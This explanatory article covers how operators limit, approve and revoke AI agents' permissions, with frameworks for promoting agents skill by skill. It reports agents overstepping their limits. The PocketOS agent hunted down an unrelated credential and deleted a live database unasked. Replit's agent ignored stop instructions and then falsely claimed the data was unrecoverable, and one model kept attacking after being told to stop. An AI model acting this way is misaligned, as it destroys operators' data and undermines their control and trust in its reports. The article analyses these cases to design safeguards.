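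A repair can reach just as many cars. In October 2021 a test car operated by Pony.ai, another driverless car company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators traced the crash to tiny rounding errors, which caused a diagnostic check to falsely indicate that the car was in the wrong place. The driving system then shut itself off less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. Pony.ai corrected the code, and the investigators accepted this as a sufficient remedy for all three cars with the fault. Three human drivers would each have needed retraining, and some might not have learned the lesson.

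Waymo's fault looks harder to repair than Pony.ai's. Pony.ai's engineers could identify the faulty calculation, but work zones differ in their cones, signs, lighting and vehicles, and a car has to recognize one it has never seen. The July update may have corrected how Waymo's cars handle the layouts that caused trouble in May without correcting whatever went wrong in November. A bad repair can also introduce the same new mistake into every car. A company can reduce this risk by first installing new software in a few cars with specialists at the wheel, which amounts to putting each update on probation. California's list of changes that require a new application does not oblige companies to do this.

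## Coding agents that deleted company data, and how permissions are limited and withdrawn

A company can limit a coding agent, which writes and runs software, by controlling which accounts, files and databases it can reach, just as Waymo can keep its cars off freeways by controlling the map that every car uses to plan its route. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent used a credential that nobody had meant it to have.

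### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion. In it, he says the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Slack's *Browse Apps* lists Anysphere as Cursor's developer. SpaceX did not yet own Cursor on the deletion date given in AI Incident Database's *Cursor*, since it completed its purchase only in August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

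The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. When it found a credential that did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, but it also worked for every other operation on the account, including deleting volumes. The agent sent Railway one deletion request. It assumed the volume belonged only to the staging environment, but the volume held the live database. Railway's server did not require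 confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

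Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that the company had restored all of the customer's data and that it also keeps disaster backups at another site. The deletion request had made the backups look unavailable. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. A backup that nobody can locate until the following week only partly protects a business that needs its bookings on Saturday morning.

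Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively a master key, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower ones existed. A token could cover a whole account, one workspace, or a single environment within one project, and Crane's covered a whole account. Abdelwahab admitted that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

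Both have a point, because the narrower tokens limit where a program can act, while Crane also wanted to limit what it can do there. A token for managing the live system's web addresses has to work in the live system, so restricting it to that system might still have left it able to delete the database. The token didn't need permission to delete volumes, and if it could only change web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete the database.

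### What Railway changed

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but this was how the system normally worked. Another customer lost a volume on April 13, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee explained that a deletion request sent by a program took effect immediately and permanently. Users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but this protection didn't cover programs, even though they act faster than people.

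After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to those requested by programs, delayed the deletion of backups as well, and promised to make the scope of each token clearer. These measures don't change the agent's judgment, so an agent could still make the same mistake, but the operator would have two days to notice before the data was deleted.

Recoverable deletion can also cause confusion. In meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer saw that deleted volumes were still listed, concluded that the command had failed and kept repeating it. Railway was holding the volumes for 48 hours before deleting them permanently, and had emailed a link for restoring them. An agent could easily misread the list the same way and look for a more forceful method. In July, another customer reported in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*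 that Railway's tool had reconnected a volume awaiting deletion but would not open the files on it. Operators who rely on being able to undo a deletion should practice doing so.

### Replit's shared database

The coding platform Replit had a similar incident in July 2025. SaaStr, which runs a community for people who build and sell business software, had spent nine days making an app by describing what it wanted to Replit's agent. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had told the agent to stop changing the code and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

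At the time, a Replit app used one database for both testing and live data, and SaaStr had not realized this. An agent building an app must be able to create, alter and delete test records, so with a single database it could do the same to the real ones. The agent did not need write access to live data, and no wording of the instructions could have removed that access.

The agent also told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that the data could not be restored. Lemkin restored it manually, according to Fortune (2025). He had nearly given up on the data because he asked the agent that had deleted it. SaaStr attributes the false answer partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups.

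Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for testing and live use, better tools for restoring old versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit's current documentation describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent cannot modify the live database. To investigate a problem there, it uses a read-only copy that stays up to date. If a user deletes a live database by mistake, Replit's support staff can recover it for up to seven days afterward.

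The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it changes the structure of the test database, for instance by removing a column, Replit applies the same change to the live database when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval. But a user who approves without reading can still lose data. If the agent renames a column and the user does not confirm that it is a rename, Replit deletes the old column and its contents.

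### The Swedish season that an agent probably did not delete

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. According to Örn's summary in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026), the newspaper's sources said the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but did not know of any AI involvement. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) repeated the claim and noted that nobody had reported what the agent was supposed to be doing on the server.

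*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the season by mistake and no AI was involved. The backup had also failed. The original sources were anonymous, and although TV4 might prefer one explanation to the other, it is hard to see why a broadcaster would invent human error to protect an AI agent. The case should not count as an agent's mistake unless better evidence appears.

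The case is still a useful comparison because, on either account, someone or something had permission to permanently erase the only finished copy of a season, and nobody needed that permission to edit television. The raw footage survived, so the producers began editing again and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. A working backup that the same user could not delete would have saved the season, whether a careless editor or an agent erased it.

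### A permission set for a coding agent

Suppose that a company like PocketOS asks an agent to repair the login page in its test system. The agent uses a helper, a second agent that runs tests and reports the results. The company might give them these permissions:

| | Coding agent | Helper agent |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Read all of it, change its own working version | Read that working version |
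| Test database | Read and write | Read and write in a temporary copy |
| Live database | Read a copy without customers' names | None |
| Web addresses | None | None |
| Storage volumes | Delete test volumes, with 48 hours to undo | None |
| Release to customers | Only after a person approves | None |
| Credential expires after | One hour | Ten minutes |

Both agents have their own accounts. If an agent uses a developer's account, its actions appear in the logs as hers, and the company cannot cut it off without locking her out too. The agent should also work in a space separate from the developer's files. PocketOS's agent found the token on the user's machine, where it could search everything the user had saved.

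Least privilege involves several kinds of limit. Crane argued that a company should be able to limit a token by operation, environment and resource, in this case to deleting one particular volume in the test system. A token limited in only one of these ways may still be dangerous. Permission to delete volumes in the test system would not help much if the test and live systems shared a volume, a possibility that PocketOS's agent later said it had not checked.

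A short-lived credential expires by itself. Crane's token was long-lived, so it still worked after it had been forgotten in a file. If it had expired after an hour, it would have been useless to the agent. But an hour is long enough for 400 deletions of nine seconds each, so credentials also need a narrow scope to limit misuse before they expire.

When a coding agent creates a helper, the helper's permissions should be a subset of the agent's own. Without this rule, an agent that could not delete a volume might create a helper that could. Shajari, who proposes a system for adjusting agents' authority, counts one set of permissions as no wider than another only if every request allowed under the first is also allowed under the second. Shajari also describes a system called CapScope, which sets a ceiling for the whole task, gives each agent its own permissions, and checks every tool call against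 the permissions of the agent that made it. CapScope stores the permissions outside the text the models read, so an agent cannot rewrite them.

Agents should need a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing customers or releasing a faulty update. The request must reach that person by a route that the agent cannot use. Crane suggested confirmation by text message or by typing the volume's name. A text message is better, because an agent can type the name as easily as a person can. Email is also better than typing the name, provided that the agent cannot access the mailbox.

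Making deletions recoverable reduces the number that need approval. If the company can restore a test volume for 48 hours after it is deleted, nobody has to approve the deletion in advance. The company should also keep backups in an account that the agent's credentials cannot reach. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its data, so one mistake appeared to destroy both.

With these permissions, PocketOS's agent would still have run into the mismatched credential and might have made the same bad decision, but it would have found no other token to use. If it had tried to delete the live volume with its own credential, the server would have rejected the request, and the agent would have had to report the problem or try something else in the test system.

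### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

PocketOS and Cursor had both given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked afterward why it had deleted the volume, the agent quoted a rule against destructive or irreversible commands and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Crane called this a confession. The agent's answer is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct.

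The quoted rule also had a gap unrelated to the agent's honesty. It prohibited destructive "git commands" (git is a program for managing versions of code), but the agent deleted the volume with a web request, so the rule did not literally apply. A careful person would see that deleting a database is worse than what the rule prohibited, and the agent wrote as much afterward. But whoever writes such rules has to foresee each dangerous action or trust the agent to extend the rules sensibly. A server that accepts only a short list of actions will refuse everything else, including actions nobody foresaw.

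Small failure rates also add up. An agent that obeys an instruction 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of disobeying at least once in 1,000 independent occasions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Actual failure rates can be much higher. In UK AISI's replays of the July security test, Mythos 5 continued its attack in 3 of 25 runs after being told not to. SaaStr's eleven warnings also failed, even though the user giving them was paying close attention.

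Crane wrote that system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, "are advisory, not enforcing". Shajari likewise argues that telling an agent to act as a research analyst may steer its behavior but does not stop it from placing a trade if it has the tools. Instructions are still worth giving because permissions don't determine which of several allowed repairs is best, and an agent that follows its instructions will attempt blocked actions less often.

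The PocketOS case also shows how withholding a permission can fail. The agent did not have a suitable credential at first, and it went looking for one. A company therefore has to remove credentials that grant the permission from everywhere the agent can reach, including old files, shared folders and the accounts of other agents.

Microsoft has proposed training its models to follow a code of conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It published the draft in September 2026, and THE Journal described it in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed this code at PocketOS would have reported the mismatched credential and stopped instead of looking for a key.

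Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody knows yet how well models will follow it. Even a well-trained model would be following an instruction, though one it learned earlier and perhaps more thoroughly than a line in a project file. The code would make dangerous attempts rarer, but the operator would still need technical limits on permissions to block the rest.

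### Withdrawing permissions from an agent at work

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). He wants an authorized person to be able to stop a model at any point during a task.

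The comparison helps because companies restrict insiders without accusing them of anything. A bank may require two signatures on a large payment even if it trusts both employees. Shajari points out that some of these controls carry over easily to software. A second signature becomes an independent approval, and an office procedure becomes a rule that a program checks. Others, such as professional duty, do not, which is a reason to give an agent tighter permissions than a person doing the same job.

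Stopping an agent also takes more steps than stopping an employee. The operator has to halt the program that runs the agent and any helpers it has started, end any open sessions, and cancel the agent's credentials and any others it created or found. At PocketOS, disabling the agent's own account would have left Crane's token working. The operator also has to deal with actions the agent has requested but other systems have not yet carried out.

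Shajari gives an example of this last problem. A trading agent gets permission to place an order, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads the operator to lower the agent's trading limit. If the program that sends orders to the broker treats every queued order as already approved, it will send an order that the agent is no longer allowed to place.

Shajari's solution is to number each version of the agent's authority. The order carries the number that was current when the agent got permission, say 41. When the limit changes, the current number becomes 42. Just before the order goes out, the last program in the chain compares the two numbers, rejects the order because they differ, and requires a new decision under the new limit. The check has to come at the point where the action takes effect, because a check at the start of the queue would have approved the order before the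 limit changed. The system also needs protection against the limit changing between the check and the action.

Revocation comes too late to stop a single action that causes serious harm. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is too little time for a person to read an alert and intervene. In such cases, the operator has to refuse the action in advance or undo it afterward. Revocation is more useful against conduct that continues. For example, UK AISI's quick response to its July security incident probably prevented further attempts.

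Stopping an agent abruptly can also cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old table to a new one, deleting each old record after copying it. If the operator stops it halfway, each table holds 5,000 records, and a program that reads only one table can't find all the customers. Databases have long prevented this with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the operator stops the agent partway through a transaction, the database returns to its earlier state.

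Not every task can work this way. If an agent is stopped halfway through sending a batch of emails, for example, nobody can unsend the first half. For those tasks, the agent should record completed steps outside its own memory, so that a person or another agent can finish or repair the work. An operator who has time can withdraw permissions in stages, first blocking new actions, then removing access once the current step finishes. In an emergency, the operator should remove all access at once, even if that leaves work half-finished. Wikipedia's administrators do much the same when they block a bot before they know what is wrong with it.

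### Permissions that depend on current evidence

The permissions in the table above stay the same until somebody changes them. Several researchers think this is a mistake, because an agent's reliability can change. One response is to set rules for widening an agent's autonomy as it proves itself, which the next section discusses. The proposals here mainly aim to reduce an agent's authority quickly when the reasons for it no longer hold.

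Shajari distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies. For example, a trading agent might pass its tests in calm markets. If the market then crashes, the test results are still valid, but they no longer apply to the conditions in which the agent is working. Under Shajari's system, the operator would record in advance which conditions each test depends on. When the market crashed, the system would identify the tests that no longer applied and automatically reduce the agent's authority, perhaps to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only. The agent could keep analyzing the market throughout.

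The same reasoning applies when an agent changes. If an operator tested an agent with version 17 of its surrounding software and it now runs on version 18, the old test result is still genuine but may not apply. The operator can suspend the agent's riskier permissions until it passes new tests, or keep only the permissions whose evidence still covers the new version. This would answer the question left open in Utah, where Doctronic can update its prescription agent during probation without restarting the count.

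Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored the agent's authority as the evidence changed, ignored changes that did not matter, and rejected orders with outdated approval. These tests show that the program follows its own rules, but not that the rules would prevent losses in a real market or work outside trading. The system can also respond only to changes that somebody measures, and a slight decline in an agent's judgment is harder to detect than a volatile market. The operator still has to decide how much authority each piece of evidence justifies.

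*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, proposes deciding separately for each action whether the agent may act alone. The system scores the trustworthiness of the information the agent has received and of its plan, multiplies the two scores, and divides by the riskiness of the action. If the result is high enough, the agent acts alone. If it is in a middle range, the system asks a person, and if it is low, the system refuses.

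For example, suppose trust in the information is 0.9 and trust in the plan is 0.8, which multiply to 0.72. If reading a log file has a risk of 0.2, the ratio is 3.6 and the agent could go ahead. If deleting a live volume has a risk of 0.9, the ratio is 0.8, and a system with a minimum of 1 would refuse. It is sensible to treat the same agent differently depending on the action, but the result depends entirely on the scores, and it is unclear where they would come from. The PocketOS agent had received no false information from an attacker, and a program scoring its plan might have rated "repair the mismatched credential" as reasonable. Only a high risk score for the deletion would then have stopped it, and an operator who knows that the deletion is so risky could remove the permission instead.

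Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that fixed permissions are inadequate. They imagine an agent that secretly runs another program and deletes everything if and only if that program eventually stops. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. So no general method can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will break its rules.

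The proof is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. The proof rules out perfectly predicting what an agent will attempt, but a server that refuses all deletions needs no prediction and would stop the imaginary agent too. The survey makes a better argument about permissions that an agent needs for legitimate work. For example, a fixed permission to read email lets an agent summarize meeting notes, but also lets it extract links for resetting passwords. In such cases an operator has to judge the particular action, which involves uncertainty, but it can simply refuse permissions that the agent doesn't need.

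### Usefulness and approval fatigue

Developers give agents wide permissions to save time. An agent that stops whenever it lacks access to something may leave a task unfinished overnight, and an agent that asks about every command needs someone there to answer. People also tire of answering. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission requests, and warned that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

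The 93% figure suggests that approving requests is dull work, but it does not prove that people were inattentive, because most of the requests may have been harmless. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the person approving them sees a dangerous one about once a week, after hundreds of harmless ones, and few people would read it as carefully as they read the first request.

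Many users eventually stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some had apparently switched from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This may work for slow mistakes, but it would not have helped with the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

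Tighter limits on what an agent can reach can reduce how often it has to ask for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes running Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed-off space with access to only certain files and websites. The agent can work freely inside the sandbox and has to ask only before going outside it. This cut permission requests by 84% among Anthropic's own staff, the only users measured. Anthropic sells the product, but the mechanism is plausible because most of a coding agent's actions affect only the project it is working on.

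An agent can be useful within strict limits if they fit its task. PocketOS's agent didn't need power over live volumes to do its work in the test system, and Replit's agent can still diagnose a fault in a live app by reading a copy of the data. The objection to strict limits is stronger for an agent that has to repair live systems, since any permission that lets it fix a database may also let it damage one. SaaStr recommends that such access be explicit, temporary and fully logged. For example, a company could take a fresh backup of one database, then give the agent access to only that database for half an hour.

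Setting up permissions still takes work, because somebody has to decide what each task needs, and a busy founder will often accept whatever token the website offers. Hosting companies can do more about this than their customers. If Railway's default token had allowed only a single operation, Crane would have needed extra steps to create a dangerous one.

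## Promotion and demotion skill by skill

Several proposals from 2026 would adjust how freely an agent can act based on its results. They define autonomy levels, from acting only with approval to acting alone, and move the agent up or down separately for each skill. Employers do this informally. A junior accountant may send routine invoices on her own for years before anyone lets her negotiate with the tax office.

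*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja of the company Pheo, June 2026) gives the most exact rules. It proposes an agent that learns to work the way one particular professional does and cannot promote itself.

### Levels and the promotion formula

| Level | What the agent may do | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 (observe only) | Watch people work, without producing anything | Discusses the agent's inferences with it |
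| L0 (sandbox) | Write drafts that have no outside effect | Reviews every draft |
| L1 (draft) | Prepare work for release | Approves each output before it goes out |
| L2 (autonomous) | Do the work alone | Steps in only for exceptions |

The agent moves from observation to L0 after a set number of sessions, once a human authorizes the move. Observation can mean recording a coach with a client or a doctor with a patient, so the operator has to settle questions of consent and confidentiality first.

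Every later promotion depends on how often a human has to correct the agent. The operator divides the outputs for one skill into windows of N consecutive outputs, and Wₜ is window number t. The correction rate of a window W is:

ρ(W) = outputs in W that a human corrected ÷ all outputs in W

A skill moves up one level only if it meets all of these conditions:

- **C1:** ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋ₖ). The correction rate is lower than it was k windows earlier. Weber and Taneja set k at 3.
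- **C2:** ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr. The correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit, τ_corr.
- **Q1:** Q(x) ≥ τ for at least a share p of the outputs in the window. Q(x) is the score that an automatic scorer gives output x, and τ is the lowest acceptable score. This condition applies only if the operator has a scorer it has validated.
- **Authorization:** H_auth = 1. A human has explicitly authorized the promotion. Otherwise H_auth is 0 and the skill stays where it is.

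The system automatically lowers a skill's level, without human involvement, if ρ(W) rises above a second limit, ρ_demote, or if the agent's requests become so unfamiliar that a measure of uncertainty exceeds a limit, u_max. Handling demotion differently from promotion is sensible because a late demotion lets mistakes through, while a late promotion only wastes a reviewer's time.

### Payment reminders at an accounting firm

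Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to write reminders to clients with overdue bills. The agent has reached L1, and the office manager reads each reminder before it goes out. Weber and Taneja leave most of the numbers to the operator, so this example uses invented ones. Each window contains 50 reminders, the promotion limit is 5%, and the demotion limit is 12%. The scorer must accept at least 90% of the reminders in a window.

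| Window | Level | Corrections | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 | 9 | 18% | Too early to compare |
| 2 | L1 | 6 | 12% | Too early to compare |
| 3 | L1 | 4 | 8% | Too early to compare |
| 4 | L1 | 2 | 4% | Promotion to L2 |
| 5 | L2 | 1 | 2% | Stays at L2 |
| 6 | L2 | 8 | 16% | Demotion to L1 |
| 7 | L1 | 5 | 10% | Fails C2 |
| 8 | L1 | 2 | 4% | Fails C1 |
| 9 | L1 | 2 | 4% | Promotion to L2 |

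In window 4, the rate is 4%, which is under the 5% limit and well below the 18% in window 1. The scorer accepts 47 of the 50 reminders, or 94%. The manager signs off, and the agent starts sending reminders itself.

During window 6, the firm stops charging charities a late fee, but the agent keeps adding it. Clients complain, the manager corrects eight reminders, and the system returns the skill to L1 without waiting for her. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes for such a decline: the professional's methods have changed, the agent has got worse, or the standard of quality has moved. Here the firm changed its methods, so the agent needs new examples. The demotion was still right, because the agent was sending incorrect bills.

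The gap between the two limits keeps the skill from moving back and forth between levels. An agent that needs correction 4% of the time in the long run will by chance have three or more corrections in about a third of its windows. If the demotion limit were also 5%, the agent would be demoted every few windows. With a limit of 12%, it would be demoted in fewer than one window in 200.

Windows 8 and 9 show a flaw in C1. The agent did equally well in both, but window 8 fails because the rate three windows earlier was 2%, while window 9 passes because the rate three windows earlier was 16%. An agent that never needed a correction could not be promoted, because its rate could not fall below zero. C1 makes sense for a trainee, whose improvement is a sign of learning, but an operator mostly needs to know whether the agent is good enough now. A low rate over several windows would be a better test.

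It would also leave less to luck. An agent that needs correction 10% of the time, twice the limit, has an 11% chance of needing two or fewer corrections in any one window of 50. The system checks every window, so over ten checks this agent has about a two-in-three chance of meeting both C1 and C2 at least once. The manager can refuse the promotion if she looks at all the windows, but she may miss the problem if she reads only the latest.

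The correction rate also depends on somebody noticing the mistakes. At L2 the manager steps in only for exceptions, so a wrong reminder that nobody complains about counts as a good one, and the 2% in window 5 may only mean that she stopped looking. She could get a more accurate figure by checking a random sample of reminders. Weber and Taneja acknowledge a related problem at the lower levels, where a low correction rate can come from a good agent or an inattentive reviewer. They recommend occasionally testing reviewers with planted errors. If the manager catches eight of ten planted errors, a measured rate of 4% suggests a true rate of about 5%.

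In Weber and Taneja's pilot, one AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including fidelity to an expert's method and clear next steps. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the researchers turned the expert's materials into guidance on method and style. It fell to 0.930 on unfamiliar topics, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. This is some evidence that a system can detect a decline and respond to it. But the pilot did not test the promotion formula, and no skill changed level. The answers were scored before any human checked them, and the researchers reported no measure of statistical uncertainty.

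### Skills, models and acceptable risk

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) also proposes four levels. At "shadow", the agent drafts an action but never carries it out. At "assist", a human approves each draft. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a human checks a sample, which would fill the gap in the reminder example. At "full", the agent acts freely and someone audits the results later.

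Each of an agent's skills has its own level. In one example, a sales agent decides alone whether a potential customer is worth pursuing, but during the same call it may only draft contract terms. Only a human can raise a level, though a simple program may lower one after a severe failure. The software that carries out the agent's actions checks the level each time, so the limit does not depend on the agent obeying it. Some actions, such as legal commitments and large refunds, need approval whatever the skill's level.

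Larsen and Moghaddam wrote a position paper and tested none of this. They don't specify how ordinary results should move a skill between levels, but Weber and Taneja's formula does. Larsen and Moghaddam judge a rollout mainly by how quickly skills reach full autonomy, checked against how often skills get worse or have to return to a lower level. A manager judged this way has a reason to approve promotions early.

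Dividing the work into skills slows promotion, because each skill needs its own evidence. The accounting firm's agent had to write 200 reminders before its first promotion to L2. If the firm used a skill only ten times a month, it would need 20 months to get as many results, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Evidence accumulates faster for broader skills, but grouping tasks together can hide a weakness, as a single count for all drugs could have done in Utah.

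A record earned with one model is only a rough guide to another. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave 15 programming tasks to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with nine attempts at each task. Tasks that were hard for one agent tended to be hard for the other, though not always. Codex solved one task six times that Claude Code solved every time, and it never solved another that Claude Code solved four times. *Soei* (2026), which proposes levels for each class of coding task, would have the operator rerun a fixed set of test tasks after a change such as a model upgrade. The system would automatically demote the agent if its results had fallen too far. This is also only a proposal, but it would catch some failures before customers did.

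A good record may not be enough for a promotion. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil in which assessors rate what an agent can do separately from what it may do. Capability runs from C1, for a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, for an agent that could run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1, where a human starts every task, to A5, where humans only set policies. The capability rating determines the highest autonomy level the agent can be allowed. Starting at that level, assessors check whether the risk is acceptable and go down a level each time it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

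ExxonMobil has deployed two systems with one level less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work toward a goal unsupervised (C4), but a human must approve consequential repairs (A3) because a badly run repair can corrupt other data. The other reads about 20,000 field reports a year and helps engineers choose equipment. It could carry out tasks itself (C3), but it may only advise (A2) because the choice of a part is hard to undo once the part is down a well.

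Weber and Taneja's formula could allow the equipment adviser to act alone once it had given enough advice that no one corrected. Under ExxonMobil's procedure, the adviser could give perfect advice for a year and stay at A2 because a rare mistake would do so much damage. ExxonMobil's approach is better for work like this, since a few hundred good results cannot rule out a rare disaster. It also allows an agent to be promoted without improving. For example, the data system could move from A2 to A3 after the company built a reliable way to reverse its repairs.

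The two deployments show only that a company can use the framework to classify two systems. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the deployments demonstrate its effectiveness in managing risk, but the paper does not compare accidents or errors with what would have happened at a higher level. It also leaves the question of how much assessors' judgments vary to future work.

### How users of Claude Code extend trust

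Most people who use agents have no formula for promoting them. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude Code users roughly doubled their use of full automatic approval between their first 50 sessions and their 750th, but also interrupted the agent more often.

If users had stopped paying attention, they would probably have interrupted less. Anthropic's staff also had good reason to relax their supervision. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

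Other explanations fit the same figures. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting a setting they never liked. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work. People who distrust the agent may also quit long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

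Trust also grew steadily while the models changed in jumps. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, went from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no sudden rise when Anthropic released a new model. If users had judged each model by its own results, their behavior would probably have changed more abruptly. Instead, they seem to have carried trust over from one model to the next, which the rule in *Soei* is meant to prevent.

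Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives stronger evidence that users approve requests out of habit. Users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each saw one request replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

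Anthropic used these results to argue that an automatic checker, rather than the user, should review each action by default. The checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But a fall from 17% to 5% is what habit would produce, and users at work face the same stream of mostly harmless requests.

Such inattention would make a promotion formula unreliable. If the accounting firm's manager caught only 13.6% of mistakes, an agent that got 30% of its reminders wrong would have a correction rate of about 4% and could qualify to work alone.

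People are more careful when they have something substantial to judge. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but 3% of its individual requests. So the growth in automatic approval probably reflects both evidence and habit, with habit strongest when users approve single commands. Following the same users through a serious mistake or a change of model would separate the two better, because trust based on evidence should fall when the evidence changes. Meanwhile, an operator who wants a meaningful correction rate should have people review plans and finished work rather than hundreds of small steps.

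### The dispute over onboarding

Joseph Fuller of Harvard argues in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (2026) that companies should treat agents more like employees and less like new technology. Each agent would have a job description, a human supervisor and regular reviews, and would work like an intern until it had proved itself. According to PYMNTS's *The Enterprise’s New Hire Is an AI Agent*, the job description should state where the agent's authority stops and when it must ask for help. The reviews should cover reliability, timeliness and the results of the whole process as well as accuracy.

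Tian Pan rejects the comparison in *Onboarding an Agent Like a Junior Engineer Is a Category Error*. A junior engineer who spends a weekend on a bug remembers it, and over months she learns things about the system that nobody wrote down. An agent has no such memory, so if someone spends an hour explaining a quirk to it, the explanation is lost when the session ends. A team that sets aside three months for the agent to "learn our conventions" will see the same mistakes in week eight as in week one.

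Pan accepts more of Fuller's advice than the title suggests, including clear instructions, small first tasks and reviews of the work. A job description is useful whether or not the worker learns anything. Pan and Fuller disagree about whether a period of good work should earn an agent more freedom. Pan thinks that agents work fluently for ten steps and then fail badly on the next without warning, and that ten clean tasks are almost no evidence of how the eleventh will go. Pan would never phase out code review.

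Ten clean tasks are weak evidence, since an agent that fails a quarter of the time would complete ten in a row about 6% of the time. The same is true of ten tasks by a person, and in both cases the solution is to observe more tasks. After 300 clean ones, an operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If an agent does not change, as Pan claims, its record is stronger evidence than a person's. An engineer changes in some ways over six months, while an unchanged agent should fail about as often as before on the same kind of task. An operator cannot use a long record to predict which task will fail, or how badly. The record supports promotion for skills where the operator can accept an occasional failure, which is close to ExxonMobil's reasoning.

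### What improves if the agent does not

Pan proposes keeping the lessons outside the agent instead. Conventions go into a file that the agent reads at the start of each session, and mistakes become tests that the operator reruns later. If an agent keeps misusing a tool, engineers redesign the tool to make that misuse impossible. The Digital Apprentice works partly this way. It stores each human correction and retrieves it for similar tasks, which changes the agent's work within hours without changing the model. The operator may retrain the model only later, once there are enough corrections. A promotion therefore applies to the model together with its instructions, stored corrections and tools, and the people who maintain them deserve part of the credit.

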